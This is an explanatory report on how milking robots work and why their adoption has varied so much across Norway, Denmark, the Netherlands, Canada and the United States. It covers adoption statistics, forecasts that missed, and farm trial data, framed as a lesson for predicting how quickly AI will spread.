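# Why milking robots spread slowly, and what their history implies for the spread of AI

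## How a milking robot works and how its spread is measured

A milking robot cleans a cow's teats, attaches the milking cups, milks her and releases her without a person taking part. Researchers and makers usually call it an automatic milking system, or AMS. Commercial farms in the Netherlands began using the first ones in 1992. By the early or mid-2020s, robots collected more than two thirds of the milk in Norway and milked a third of the cows in Denmark. In the United States, the common type of robot collected only 6 percent of the milk in 2021, according to *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026).

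Milking robots could do the job in the 1990s. Thirty years later, they had replaced most human milking in one rich country and very little of it in another. Anyone who forecasts AI's effect on jobs from what the software can do has to allow for a similar delay between capability and adoption, or explain why it will be shorter.

### Milking before the robot

A cow makes milk continuously from the birth of a calf until the farmer dries her off, usually about ten months later. Someone has to milk her before the pressure in her udder hurts her and slows milk production. Most farms milk twice a day and some three times. *State of the art of automatic milking systems* (Rossing and Hogewerf, 1997) described this seven-day-a-week routine as a heavy load for the farmer, and noted that many high-yielding cows come into the parlour with heavy udders. *Robotic milking in dairy farming* (Rossing, Hogewerf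 and colleagues, 1997) estimated that a third daily milking adds about 1,000 kg of milk per lactation (the milking period after one calving). Farmers could hope to get that extra milk from a robot without working a third shift.

Machines have long done the suction in milking. Four cups with flexible liners hang on the teats, a vacuum draws the milk, and a pulsator opens and closes the liners. The milker does the other steps, which are listed in Wageningen University & Research's Dutch dairy handbook, *Handboek Melkveehouderij 2023-2024* (2023): wiping the udder and teats, drawing the first squirts and checking them for signs of disease, waiting about a minute for the hormone that releases the milk, attaching the cups, taking them off when the flow stops (on many farms a device now does this), and dipping or spraying the teats with disinfectant. According to the handbook, milking and related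 chores take up 30 to 40 percent of the labour on a dairy farm.

In a tie-stall barn, the farmer tethers each cow in her own stall, and the milker carries the cups from cow to cow and connects them to a pipeline overhead. The common type of robot stays in one place and the cows have to walk to it, so a farmer with a tie-stall barn generally can't use one without rebuilding.

Cows milked in a parlour live loose in the barn. For milking, they gather in a holding pen and file into a room used only for milking, where the milker stands in a pit with the udders at a convenient height. According to the Wageningen figures, one person in a herringbone parlour, where the cows stand at an angle to the pit, can milk 50 to 55 cows an hour with 12 places and 75 to 80 with 20. In a rotary parlour, the cows stand on a turning platform, and one person can milk 100 to 110 an hour with 24 places.

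On big farms, robots have to compete with large rotaries, which work like assembly lines. *Risk Factors of Forced Take-Off in Dairy Cows* describes one with a crew of five. The first worker draws the first milk and applies disinfectant, two more wipe the teats, a fourth attaches the cups, and the fifth helps out and rests before they all switch jobs. A new stall passes every 5.3 seconds. At that speed, a 100-stall rotary could theoretically milk 679 cows an hour, according to *The Association of Delayed Milk Ejection with Milking Performance in Holstein Cows*.

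### One visit to a box robot

The common type of milking robot, the box robot, is a single stall with a mechanical arm. Cows enter one at a time, mostly when they choose. During milking, the stall dispenses concentrate, an energy-rich feed. De Koning, in *Automatic milking*, considered this feed the main reason cows come. Farmers can also encourage visits by laying out the barn so that cows pass the robot, or have to go through it, to reach the feed fence.

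An electronic reader identifies the cow as she steps in, and the software checks whether she is due for milking. If she has come too early, she leaves unmilked. Wieland and ten Have (2025), in *The Association of Delayed Milk Ejection and Milk Production in Dairy Cows*, give the settings on a Canadian farm with about 1,350 cows and 20 robots from the Dutch maker Lely. A cow in her first 80 days after calving could be milked up to 5.4 times a day, a cow in mid-lactation up to 3.2 times, and a cow within three weeks of drying off up to 1.8 times. At least four hours had to pass between milkings. The cows averaged 3.0 milkings a day.

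If the cow is due for milking, the robot cleans her teats. On the Canadian farm, rotating brushes cleaned each teat for two or three seconds, the machine disinfected the brushes, and then the brushes went over each teat again for another second. Other makes wash the teats with water and air inside a cup. Robots clean every teat the same way however dirty it is, and a human milker is better at adjusting the cleaning.

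Then the machine has to find the teats, which gave the inventors the most trouble. Today's robots use lasers, cameras or both. Changing light, dirt and hair on the skin, a leg in the way and the animal's movement all make the teats harder to detect, and *Research on Detection and Tracking Technology of Cow Teats* treats these as current problems in 2026. The arm attaches the cups one after another. On the Canadian farm, the first cup went on about 70 seconds after the brush first touched the cow.

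An udder has four quarters, each with its own teat. The robot milks each quarter separately and removes the cup when that quarter's milk stops flowing. Sensors record the amount of milk and its electrical conductivity, which can indicate udder infection, and on some makes also its temperature, colour and cell count. The robot can divert suspect milk away from the tank. This replaces the milker's visual check of the first squirts, and the law had to allow for it. De Koning, in a later paper also titled *Automatic milking*, quotes a text proposed for the European Union's hygiene rules that required a check "by the milker or by a method achieving similar results".

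Finally, the robot disinfects the teats and opens the gate. The farmer receives lists of cows that came too seldom or gave abnormal milk, and has to check those cows in person. Because milking goes on day and night, someone must always be on call.

How many cows can one box serve? De Koning's arithmetic divides a visit into handling time, which studies put at two to four minutes, and the time the milk flows:

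milkings per day = minutes in use ÷ (handling time + milk per visit ÷ flow rate)

A robot in use 80 percent of the time works 19.2 hours, or 1,152 minutes, a day. Rinsing, cleaning and refused visits fill the rest. If handling takes 2.5 minutes and a cow gives 10 kg of milk at 2.5 kg a minute, each visit lasts 6.5 minutes. The robot can then do 177 milkings a day, close to the 180 that Wageningen University & Research use as a rule of thumb. At three milkings per cow per day, that is enough for 59 cows, within the 55 to 60 that De Koning gives. Duplessis, Vasseur and colleagues (2021), in *Performance perception of Canadian dairy producers*, found slightly lower averages in practice, just above 50 cows per robot.

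Farmers can therefore add capacity only in steps of about 60 cows. A farmer with 80 cows must buy a second box and leave much of it idle, or keep fewer cows. Some makers have sold robots in which one arm serves several stalls, but each extra stall adds less capacity than the first.

### From the first cow to a product

Rising wages were the main reason for trying to automate milking fully. De Koning dates the first ideas to the mid-1970s. Machines that removed the cups and sprayed the teats were becoming common, but the cups still had to be attached by hand. In 1983 two teachers at a farm school in the Dutch village of Oenkerk, Roelof Middel and Rinke Oenema, and their students got a computer-controlled machine to milk a cow. *Vallen en opstaan* ("Falling and getting up"; Rijnsburger, 2020) traces the developments that followed. Two companies, Vicon and Gascoigne Melotte, showed prototypes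 in 1988 and hoped to have a product by 1990, but neither did. Vicon withdrew, and a management buyout produced a new firm, Prolion. In 1992 Prolion and the milking-machine maker Manus launched the Miros, which had one arm on rails serving two stalls.

Lely, known for its field machinery, had been patenting ideas for automatic milking since 1985 (Lely 2025), and in 1992 it installed prototypes of its Astronaut robot on two Dutch farms. Lely's company history dates the robot's official market launch to 1995. Fullwood entered the market in 1997 with an arm licensed from Lely, and the Swedish firm now called DeLaval followed in 1998.

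The early machines worked badly. Prolion's robots located the teats by ultrasound, using the right front teat as a reference point, and they often missed. After several failed attempts, the stall let the cow out. Mechanics who hardly knew the machines spent days and nights on farms, and during a breakdown the cows went unmilked. Rijnsburger reports that many Prolion customers got rid of the robot and went back to a parlour or bought another make. A laser and camera replaced the ultrasound in 2004, too late to save the brand. The Netherlands had about 400 robots around 2000 and added a net 80 in 2004. According to Feenstra's *Dertig jaar melkrobot* ("Thirty years of the milking robot", 2022), sales picked up in earnest from 2005. At least fifteen brands had come onto the market, and five were left in 2022.

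### When did the robot become feasible?

A technology is technically feasible, in the sense that matters for adoption, once it can do a task reliably in ordinary commercial use. The robotic milking of the cow in Oenkerk does not meet that test. Feasibility is usually dated to 1992, and de Koning's account supports that date. According to de Koning, prototypes showed early on that the idea could work, but it took a decade to develop reliable, integrated systems and another five years for adoption to reach a noticeable level.

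Given the record of breakdowns, though, "reliable" is a generous word for the robots of 1992. Lely did not open sales until 1995. *Robotic milkmaids to become a commercial reality* (Spencer, 1999) wrongly presented DeLaval's machine as the first of its kind, and its title put commercial use in the future. *Introduction to the Understanding Automatic Milking Systems Article Series* (Goldsmith) mentions the 1992 installation but dates the introduction of robots to the late 1990s and early 2000s. A strict reader could defend 1998, when adoption began to climb in north-western Europe and a second generation of machines was on sale. It is probably best to count from 1992, because that is at least the date of a recorded event, but engineers may still have been finishing the product for up to six years of any lag measured from then.

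Milking robots also became practical at different times for different farms. A box that serves 60 cows suited a family farm in the 1990s, but a dairy with thousands of cows would have needed dozens. DeLaval didn't present a robotic rotary until 2010. It had five arms and 24 places and could milk 90 cows an hour, fewer than the 100 to 110 that one person can milk in an ordinary rotary of the same size.

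### Adoption share, adoption lag and substitution

An adoption share is the proportion of a sector that uses a technology, and it depends on what one counts. In an invented district with ten farms, six keep 50 cows each, three keep 100 each and one keeps 900, for 1,500 cows in all. Each cow on a farm with robots gives 10,000 kg of milk a year, and each cow on the other farms gives 8,000 kg.

| Who buys robots | Share of farms | Share of cows | Share of milk |
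|---|---|---|---|
| The three 100-cow farms | 30% | 20% | 24% |
| The 900-cow farm alone | 10% | 60% | 65% |

Differences this large occur in practice. McFadden and Raff report that 46 percent of American dairy farms had automatic cup removal in 2021, and that those farms produced 83 percent of the milk. Comparing one country's share of farms with another's share of milk can therefore make one country look far ahead when it isn't.

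Counts of machines are even less reliable. Feenstra reports an estimate from Lely and DeLaval of about 80,000 robots worldwide in 2022, while Goldsmith cites 35,000 units for the same year. A robot with several stalls can count as one machine or several, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

The adoption lag is the number of years between technical feasibility and a stated adoption share. It depends on the starting date, the share chosen and what is counted, such as farms or cows. In the Netherlands, nearly 5,000 of just over 15,000 dairy farms used robots in 2022, so the lag to roughly a third of farms was 30 years if measured from 1992, or 24 if measured from 1998. The lag to a third of Dutch cows could differ.

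Substitution is narrower than adoption and means that the technology replaces hours of human work. A robot does the milking, but people still check the lists, fetch the cows that stay away, clean the stall and answer alarms. Wageningen University & Research put the average labour saving at about 15 percent compared with the old milking system, although milking makes up 30 to 40 percent of the work. If the three robot farms in the invented district account for 30 percent of its working hours and each saves 15 percent, the district needs 4.5 percent fewer hours. The saved hours do not necessarily lower wage bills. De Koning observed that owners of farms with more than one full-time worker could cut labour, but that quite often the family spent the time on sports and on one another.

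## Adoption counts by country and herd size

Countries count milking robots in different ways. Norway, Denmark and Canada rely on milk recording, a service that measures each cow's yield at regular intervals on member farms. In Norway, 97.8 percent of dairy herds belonged to it in 2025, according to Mikalsen, Smistad and Roalkvam, in *Statistikksamling fra Ku- og Geitekontrollen 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the dairy cooperative TINE. The Danish figures in SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026) leave out herds that don't take part in recording, and so do the Canadian ones in Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Dairy barns by type in Canada*. (SEGES is a Danish farm advisory organisation.)

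The Dutch counts come from KOM, a foundation that looks after the quality of maintenance on milking equipment. The trade press publishes its totals, for example in Melkvee's *Populariteit melkrobot blijft toenemen* (2018) and Mons's *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie* (2024). The United States has only a sample survey, which first included a question about robots in 2016.

*Development of AMS in the Nordic countries between 1996 and 2014* (Sigurdsson, Justesen and colleagues, 2015) adds up national figures for the five Nordic countries at the end of 2014, and Dairy Global's *Nordic region* (2022) gives the shares for the end of 2020. *Wirtschaftlichkeit und Verfahrenskosten beim AMS* (Heber, 2013) covers one German state, Saxony, where the number of robot farms grew from 13 to 37 in three years.

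| Country or region | Date | Share of farms | Share of cows | Share of milk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2025 | about 43% | 67.8% | 69% | Mikalsen and colleagues |
| Denmark | July 2026 | 40.1% | 33.6% | – | SEGES |
| Netherlands | July 2018 | about 23% | – | – | Melkvee |
| Netherlands | 2023 | 33% | – | – | Mons |
| Canada | 2023 | 18% (of barns) | – | – | Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada |
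| United States | 2016 | 1% | – | 4% | McFadden and Raff |
| United States | 2021 | 4% | – | 6% | McFadden and Raff |
| Nordic countries | end of 2014 | 16.3% | 27.8% | 28.7% | Sigurdsson and colleagues |
| Nordic countries | end of 2020 | 31% | 35% | 38% | Dairy Global |
| Saxony (Germany) | December 2012 | – | 4.0% | – | Heber |

Norway's share of farms with robots is an estimate. TINE knows that 1,315 farms send their robot data through a shared Nordic link and that these are about half of all farms with robots. That means roughly 2,600 of 6,108 farms have robots.

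### How slow was it?

Norwegian farmers started using milking robots later than the Dutch but adopted them faster, reaching a third of farms in 20 years rather than 30. Norway's first robot began milking in 2000, and just over 160 farms used one by February 2006, according to *Automatiske melkingssystemer* (Kjesbu, Flaten and Knutsen, 2006). At the end of 2014, 1,376 farms had robots, or 15 percent of the country's dairy herds. Six years later, 2,453 did, or 34 percent. Norwegian farmers had missed most of the robots' unreliable early years, which may explain part of the difference.

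Some older milking equipment spread slowly too. McFadden and Raff report that American farmers still milked about 90 percent of their cows by hand into the early 1940s, and about half in 1950. The milking machine took over about 40 percent of the cows in roughly a decade. Parlours took much longer to spread. A farmer could install a milking machine in his existing barn, but a parlour required construction. The herringbone parlour reached the United States in 1957, and in 1971 parlours of all types still made up only 17 percent of milking facilities. By 2000, 38 percent of dairy farms had a parlour, and by 2021, 57 percent did. Because farms with parlours are large, 88 percent of American milk came from parlours by then.

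By that standard, robots spread quickly in Norway and slowly in the United States, where 4 percent of farms had them 29 years after the first Dutch installations.

Feenstra puts the number of milking robots in the world at 800 in 2000, so the estimate of 80,000 for 2022 implies average growth of 23 percent a year. Goldsmith's much lower figure of 35,000 would still imply 19 percent. The makers' own figures fit the higher total better. By 2022 GEA had sold about 13,000 robots and Fullwood about 3,500, and BouMatic and SAC together had about 3,700 in operation. That adds up to 20,200, although some of the robots sold must have gone out of use since. Lely claimed more than half of the market and DeLaval more than 30 percent, which leaves less than 20 percent for everyone else. But 20,200 robots would be 58 percent of a world total of 35,000, 40 percent of 50,000 and 25 percent of 80,000. Even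 25 percent is somewhat too high, but subtracting the scrapped machines could account for the difference.

### Barns in Norway and Canada

Norway leads the table, yet 44 percent of its dairy herds were in tie-stall barns in 2025. These herds are small, so loose housing held 75.9 percent of the cows. Robots milked 67.8 percent of all cows. Since box robots rarely work in tie-stall barns, they must have milked about nine in ten loose-housed cows (67.8 ÷ 75.9). Most of the Norwegian cows still milked by people are in tie-stall barns.

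The some 2,600 farms with robots average about 54 robot-milked cows each, close to the 55 to 60 that one box can serve. The remaining herds average about 19 cows. At the end of 2020, Norway's 2,453 robot farms had a total of 2,571 boxes, so nearly all had just one.

Tie-stall barns have long been disappearing in Norway. The share of holdings with cows that had tied places fell from 94 percent in 1999 to 75 percent in 2013, according to Statistics Norway's *Holdings housing cows, number of places for cows*. TINE's 44 percent covers only dairy herds, so it isn't exactly comparable, but the decline is clear. In 2025, the share of cows milked by robots rose by 3.2 percentage points, while the share in loose housing rose by 2.6.

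Canada has far more tie-stall barns for its size of industry, and far fewer robots. In 2023, 1,137 barns in milk recording had robots and 5,096 did not. (One heading dates the robot table to 2017, but the chart that goes with it has 2023.) Broken down by type of barn, the figures look like two different countries:

| Canadian barns, 2023 | With robots | Without robots | Share with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
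| Free-stall (loose housing) | 1,068 | 1,372 | 44% |
| Tie-stall | 65 | 3,640 | 2% |

Of the 65 tie-stall barns with robots, 59 were in Quebec. Among free-stall barns, 59 percent in Quebec had robots, compared with 40 percent in Ontario. Quebec's overall share was misleadingly low, at 15 percent of recorded barns compared with 18 percent in Ontario, because Quebec has 2,375 tie-stall barns without a robot, more than twice as many as Ontario.

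Loose housing alone doesn't guarantee that robots will be widely adopted. British Columbia had almost no tie-stall barns left, but only 31 percent of its barns had robots. Its free-stall barns without robots held 212 cows on average, compared with 153 in Quebec's.

Grazing herds pose another difficulty because cows in distant paddocks have to walk to the robot. *Automated Milking Systems delivers comparable performance to conventional systems*, from the New South Wales Department of Primary Industries in Australia, reports that this partly explains why robots there don't lead to the more frequent milking seen in European barns. In 2015 a manager at Lely estimated that robots milked between 1 and 5 percent of the cows in Australia and New Zealand, and gave the same range for China, Russia and the United States.

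### A larger share of fewer farms

An adoption share can rise without anyone buying a robot. In July 2024, 654 of 1,901 recorded Danish herds had robots, according to SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2024). Two years later it was 707 of 1,762. The share went up by 5.7 percentage points, from 34.4 to 40.1. To see how much of this came from farms closing, one can leave the number of robot herds at 654 and let only the total fall:

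654 ÷ 1,901 = 34.4%

654 ÷ 1,762 = 37.1%

707 ÷ 1,762 = 40.1%

If no robot farm closed, about 2.7 of the 5.7 points came from other farms closing and 3.0 from the 53 additional robot herds. Adding the 53 herds before subtracting the closed farms, rather than after, raises the part due to closures only slightly, to 2.9 points.

The assumption matters more, because some farms with robots probably did close, in which case more than 53 must have adopted them. A herd can also drop out of the statistics by leaving milk recording. But the total number of recorded herds fell by 139 in two years, and that alone would have raised the share of herds with robots.

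Counting cows avoids most of this problem, because the cows of a closing farm mostly end up on other farms. The number of recorded cows in Denmark barely changed, from 495,346 in 2024 to 496,686 in 2026. Robot herds gained about 21,200 cows, and their share of all recorded cows rose from 29.4 to 33.6 percent. If the 53 additional robot herds were of average size, they added about 11,800 of those cows. The other 9,400 or so came from growth in the average robot herd, from 223 cows to 236. So robot milking did spread in Denmark, but more slowly than the share of farms suggests.

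The Dutch figures follow the same pattern. In July 2018, just over 4,000 of nearly 17,500 farms had robots. In 2023, 9,510 of 14,239 farms milked conventionally, leaving 4,729 with robots. The share with robots rose by about 10 points, but half of that rise would have happened even if the number of robot farms had stayed at 4,000, because the total number of farms fell.

The number of robot farms has barely changed recently. Melkvee's *Voor het eerst meer melkrobotbedrijven dan visgraat melkstallen* (2022) reports 4,723 on 1 May 2022, six fewer than in the later count. Robots kept selling well during this period, but many buyers were replacing an old robot, as KOM had already noted in Melkvee's *Vervanging oude melkrobots komt op stoom* (2019).

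A newer Dutch figure is much higher and almost certainly wrong, at least for robots. *Position Paper Versnelling robotisering* (2026), by LTO, the country's main farmers' organisation, reports that more than 85 percent of about 15,000 dairy farms milk "fully automated". That would be some 12,750 farms, 8,000 of which would have had to install robots in about two years. Dutch farmers installed 124 boxes in the first two months of 2024, and a farm often needs two. LTO may have included parlours where a device removes the cups. Its total is also out of date, since the Netherlands had 13,900 dairy farms in 2024, according to Buning's *Melkveestapel krimpt met 30.000 koeien*.

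In Norway the share of dairy farms with milking robots rose from 34 percent in 2020 to 43 percent in 2025. Most of that rise came from farm closures. The number of dairy herds fell from 7,214 to 6,108, while the number of robot farms grew by only about 150.

### The Danish setback

Denmark had three robot farms in 1996, the first in the Nordic countries. By January 2002 it had almost 150, according to LandbrugsInfo's *Arbejdsforbrug ved automatisk malkning*. At the end of 2011 it had more than 800, about a fifth of all Danish dairy farms, and Dunn's *Computer competence* (2013) describes the country as the world leader up to that point. The market then collapsed. Trine Barrett, an adviser at the Danish Knowledge Centre for Agriculture, told Dunn that only about ten farms had built new systems in 2011, and in 2012 the numbers of robot farms and milking boxes both fell.

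The dates are uncertain. Sigurdsson and colleagues write that growth stopped after the financial crisis of 2008. Dunn reports 244 robot farms in 2008 and more than 800 three years later. If only ten were new in 2011, almost 550 would have had to start in 2009 and 2010, right after the crisis, which makes the figure of 244 hard to believe. In both accounts, however, a country with a high adoption share went through several years with hardly any new adopters.

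They give different reasons. The experts Dunn cites blamed thin margins and difficulty getting credit. Some farmers who had switched also had trouble with milk quality: more free fatty acids, which can spoil the taste, and higher cell counts, a sign of udder infection. Sigurdsson and colleagues suggest that the main reason might be herd size. Danish farms had an average of 162 cows in 2014, compared with 78 in Sweden, 34 in Finland and 21 in Norway. Large farms have more to gain from a rotary or another fast parlour. The number of robot farms was still growing in the other four Nordic countries.

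Credit explains the timing better than herd size does, because herds grow gradually and adoption stopped abruptly. Herd size may explain why the recovery has been weak. Denmark had 824 robot farms at the end of 2014. In July 2026 it had 707 in milk recording, so the total matches 2014 only if more than a hundred unrecorded herds also have robots. Denmark has therefore probably had little or no net gain in robot farms since 2014. The share of farms with robots still doubled, from about 20 to 40 percent, because more than half of the farms without them went out of business or left milk recording.

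Danish farms with robots average 236 cows, enough for about four milking boxes, while those without robots average 313. In the Nordic region as a whole in 2014, farms with robots had the larger herds, averaging 91 cows compared with 46 on other farms.

### Herd size in the United States

American dairy farms range from a few dozen cows to many thousands, so the survey allows a comparison of herd sizes within one country. Almost no farms with 10 to 49 cows used robots in 2016 or 2021. Between those years, the share using robots rose from 3 to 13 percent among farms with 150 to 499 cows and fell from 5 to 3 percent among farms with 500 or more.

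In 2016, the largest farms were the most likely to have robots, as with most dairy technology. In 2021, midsized farms were the most likely to have them. USDA Economic Research Service's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* attributes their lead to small farms' unpaid family labour and large farms' already low labour cost per unit of milk.

McFadden and Raff warn that these estimates are imprecise. Few farms in the sample had robots, and the standard errors are so large that the changes between years are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The same applies to differences between regions, such as the 8 percent of farms in the Fruitful Rim (the department's name for an area including much of the Pacific coast and Florida) against 1 percent in the Northern Crescent in 2016. The drop among the largest farms could easily be chance. The jump to 13 percent in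 the middle size class is bigger and fits the capacity of a box robot, but it is also based on a small number of farms with robots.

In the survey, most American farms with robots have 50 to 149 cows. The adoption rate is highest among farms with 150 to 499 cows, but there are far fewer of them. The 6 percent figure is the share of milk produced on farms that use robots. About half of those farms also reported a parlour. Some may have meant a cluster of robot boxes, but others may milk part of the herd with machines attached by hand, in which case robots collect less than 6 percent.

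The national share is low largely because most American cows live in large herds. In 1987 half of them lived on farms with fewer than 80 cows. By 2017 half lived on farms with more than 1,300, and a dairy with 1,300 cows would need about 22 milking boxes. The robotic rotary was meant for farms of this size, but McFadden and Raff's contacts in the industry and at universities thought that fewer than ten American farms had a fully robotic rotary in 2024.

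### The forecast for 2025

In Dairy Global's *Milking automation is gaining popularity* (2015), milking machine manufacturers predicted that robots would milk half the herds in north-west Europe by 2025. At the time, robots milked about a quarter of the cows in Denmark and the Netherlands, the two leading countries.

Norway easily passed the forecast level, but the two leaders, Denmark and the Netherlands, did not. In January 2025, 666 of 1,854 recorded Danish herds (35.9 percent) had robots, and these herds held 30.6 percent of the cows (SEGES, 2025). A year later the shares were 38.8 percent of herds and 32.5 percent of cows (SEGES, 2026). Denmark's share of cows was still less than a third of the way from a quarter to a half. In the Netherlands, a third of farms had robots in 2023. The article described robot numbers in England, France and Germany as growing steadily but behind the leaders.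 Unless those countries overtook Denmark and the Netherlands by a wide margin, the region as a whole also missed the forecast.

René Meyer Johannsen, chief executive of the Danish manufacturer SAC, also expected robots to milk 20 to 25 percent of cows in North America by 2025, and less than 5 percent in New Zealand and China. In the United States, which has most of North America's cows, robots collected at most 6 percent of the milk in 2021, so their share would have had to more than triple in four years to match his prediction.

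Another manager, Harm Ypma of the German firm GEA, thought that robot arms in conventional parlours might overtake box robots within five to ten years. That did not come close to happening in the United States, where only a handful of farms have robotic rotaries.

These people sold milking equipment, so they had reason to be optimistic. They made assumptions that could be checked later. They assumed rising labour costs would push farmers towards robots, and Johannsen expected the cost of buying and maintaining one to halve in a decade.

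But their forecast was too high even on their own figures. About half of the farmers who built new barns in 2015 chose robots. Suppose that milking equipment lasts 20 years, so that half of all farms make a new choice in a decade, and that half of these choose robots. Starting from 25 percent, the share after ten years is

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 50% = 37.5%

To reach 50 percent in that time, three quarters of the buyers would have had to choose robots. The calculation assumes the 20 years and ignores closures, but the result is close to what happened in Denmark. The share of new buyers who choose a technology is always higher than the share of farms that have it, so anyone who mistakes the first for the second will expect the change too soon.

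By 2022 the forecast had changed, and Feenstra reports a general expectation that more than half of Dutch dairy farms would have robots in ten years. The share could get close to half without any new adopters, because the total number of Dutch dairy farms is falling. It fell by 23 percent between 2017 and 2024. At that pace about 10,300 farms will be left in 2032, and the 4,729 that had robots in 2023 will make up 46 percent of them if they all survive.

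### What can the counts show about causes?

The quality of the machines can't explain the gap in adoption between countries, because farmers in Norway and the United States can buy robots from the same makers. Most of the gap must come from differences in the farms or the conditions they work under.

It is harder to tell which differences between countries explain adoption, because Norway differs from the United States in herd size, wages, farm support and housing rules. Herd size alone doesn't explain how countries rank. Danish farms have more than twice as many cows as Dutch ones, and a larger share of Danish farms use robots. Most Canadian herds would suit one or two robotic milking boxes, but four in five of the recorded barns have none.

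Comparisons within a country are better, because wages and farm policy vary less. The Canadian gap between 44 and 2 percent is therefore strong evidence that the type of barn matters, but it doesn't prove that tie-stalls hold back farmers who would otherwise buy a robot. A farmer who wants a robot may build a free-stall barn for it, and is then counted as a free-stall farmer with a robot. This has probably happened often in Quebec, where most free-stall barns have robots. Herd size raises the same doubt, since a farmer who buys a second box has a good reason to add cows to use its capacity.

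Farm closures make adoption counts even harder to interpret. If farms with robots survive longer, the robots may have helped them, or the owners may have been able to afford robots because their farms were already secure. American farmers with robots had an average net worth of $5.7 million, against $3.4 million for those without. When the number of Danish robot farms fell in 2012, some owners may have gone back to a parlour and others may have quit dairying with the robot still in the barn, but both would have lowered the national total in the same way.

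## Trials and measurements of robots and cows

On a working farm, a box robot milks less often than its theoretical capacity allows. In *Effect of cow traffic system on cow performance and AMS capacity*, Markey (2013) gathered a year of records from 165 Danish and Dutch farms, starting in July 2011. Each robot had about 55 cows and did roughly 140 milkings a day, collecting between 1,530 and 1,584 kg of milk. De Koning's formula, with the values used earlier, gives a capacity of 177 milkings a day.

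The shortfall of 37 has two causes of about equal size. A milking took a little over seven minutes instead of six and a half, so even a robot in use for de Koning's 19.2 hours would have done only 160 milkings a day. The robots also milked for only about 17 hours a day, with the rest taken up by cleaning, refused visits and waiting for cows.

The average cow therefore got about 2.5 milkings a day, and some of the gaps between them were long. *Adapting Current Practices for AMS* (Bach, 2018) cites measurements in which 67 percent of the intervals lasted 6 to 12 hours, 11 percent were shorter and 21.5 percent were longer. More than a fifth of the intervals were thus longer than the 12 hours between milkings in a parlour on an even twice-daily schedule, even though farmers had fetched some of the late cows. Long and uneven intervals are associated with more udder infections, and also with lower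 milk yield, especially in cows that have calved more than once.

Makes of robot differ a good deal in speed. For *Comparative Evaluation of a Domestic Automatic Milking System and a Commercial System* (2025), Lim, Eom and colleagues divided 50 cows between a new Korean robot and Lely's Astronaut A4, in barns with the same layout, and followed them for three months. Their capacity figures assume 20 hours of use a day, and the minutes in the stall are calculated from them.

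| | Korean robot, first-calf cows | Korean robot, older cows | Lely robot, first-calf cows | Lely robot, older cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milkings per cow per day | 2.35 | 2.48 | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| Minutes in the stall | 9.4 | 12.8 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Cows one robot could serve | 54 | 38 | 64 | 66 |

In practice, farmers don't fill the Lely robot to that level. The seven Polish farms in *Modeling the Adaptation of Dairy Cows to Automatic Milking Systems* used the same model and kept 55 to 58 cows per robot, about as many as the Danish and Dutch farms.

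### Attaching the cups

Rijnsburger describes early ultrasound robots that often missed the teats. Later machines fail much less often. In *Free cow traffic in automatic milking systems (AMS)*, the share of unsuccessful milkings ranged from 1.9 to 12.2 percent across the free-traffic farms, with a median of 3.2 percent. A robot doing 140 milkings a day would fail four or five times a day on the median farm and 17 times on the worst.

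Both robots in the Korean trial completed every milking that the observers watched, and needed about five attempts to attach four cups. But the observers watched for only seven days, from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., and all the cows were healthy. Two of the paper's authors work for the maker of the Korean robot.

The shape of the udder affects how well the robot's arm works. The arm needs room under the udder, and the camera or laser has to tell four teats apart. Teats that touch or point sideways cause extra attempts to attach the cups, which use up time in the box, and a failed attachment leaves milk in the udder until the next visit. *Relationship Between Subclinical Mastitis Occurrence and Pathogen Prevalence* describes a herd of 460 cows, milked by Lely and DeLaval robots, in which most animals had poorly shaped udders and teats and the robots often had difficulty connecting the cups. The farm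 routinely singed the hair off the udders with a flame, partly to help the robots detect the teats.

Cows also kick the cups off. *Genetic, farm, and lactation effects on behavior and performance of US Holsteins* analysed 1.1 million milkings of 1,714 cows on three farms. Cows in their first lactation had a kick-off rate of 15 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for mature cows. They also gave milk more slowly, at 1.73 kg a minute compared with 2.05, so a 10 kg milking takes almost a minute longer.

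### Cows that don't come

Farmers can let cows choose when to visit the robot or use gates to steer them. With free traffic, cows walk between the lying area, the feed and the robot as they like. With guided traffic, one-way gates make them pass a checkpoint on the way to or from the feed, and a cow due for milking has to go through the robot. In the strictest version, often called forced traffic, cows can reach the feed only through the robot.

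*Forced traffic in automatic milking systems* (Bach, Devant and colleagues, 2009) compared forced and free traffic on the same 85 cows, with three months under each. Under forced traffic, cows averaged 2.5 milkings a day and came to 2.4 of them on their own. Under free traffic, they averaged 2.2 and came to only 1.7 on their own, so staff had to fetch each cow about once every two days. In a group of 55, staff would have to fetch about 27 cows a day. But forced traffic cut meals from 10.1 to 6.6 a day, and the extra milkings produced no extra milk.

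Farm records show the same pattern. Farmers in Markey's sample reported fetching 24 cows per robot per day under free traffic with a waiting area and 17 under guided traffic. Cows under guided traffic gave 0.6 to 0.7 kg less milk. *Factors associated with increased milk production for automatic milking systems* (Tremblay, Hess and colleagues, 2016) also found more milk per cow and per robot under free traffic, on 635 North American farms. Farmers in both studies chose their own system, so other differences in management could explain part of the gap. Still, a farmer who chooses free traffic should expect to fetch more cows.

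Lame cows are among those that stay away from the robot. In *Disentangling the relationships between lameness, milking frequency and milk production*, van den Borne, Di Giacinto Villalobos and Hogeveen (2022) examined records of 1,608 cows in 87 Dutch robot herds. Of these cows, 27 percent were mildly lame and 11 percent severely lame. A severely lame cow gave 3.9 kg less milk a day. Lameness directly caused 1.4 kg of this loss, and fewer milkings caused the other 2.5 kg. A lame cow probably loses less milk in a parlour, because someone brings her in with the others.

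Figures from Ontario suggest a much larger loss. In eDairyNews' *Robots milking cows on almost 20 per cent of Canadian dairy farms*, Trevor DeVries, who leads research on dairy robots at the University of Guelph, describes a 2019 study of 75 robot herds. Roughly a quarter of the cows were lame, but the share ranged from 10 to 60 percent between farms. Each additional five percentage points of lameness was associated with about 1 kg less milk, from which DeVries calculated a difference of about 11 kg between the best and worst herds.

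Lameness alone can't explain that. If each additional lame cow loses 3.9 kg, then five more of them in a herd of 100 lower the average by

5 × 3.9 kg ÷ 100 = 0.2 kg

That is a fifth of the difference in Ontario. Farms with many lame cows probably have other problems too, such as poor stalls or feeding, that lower the yield of the whole herd.

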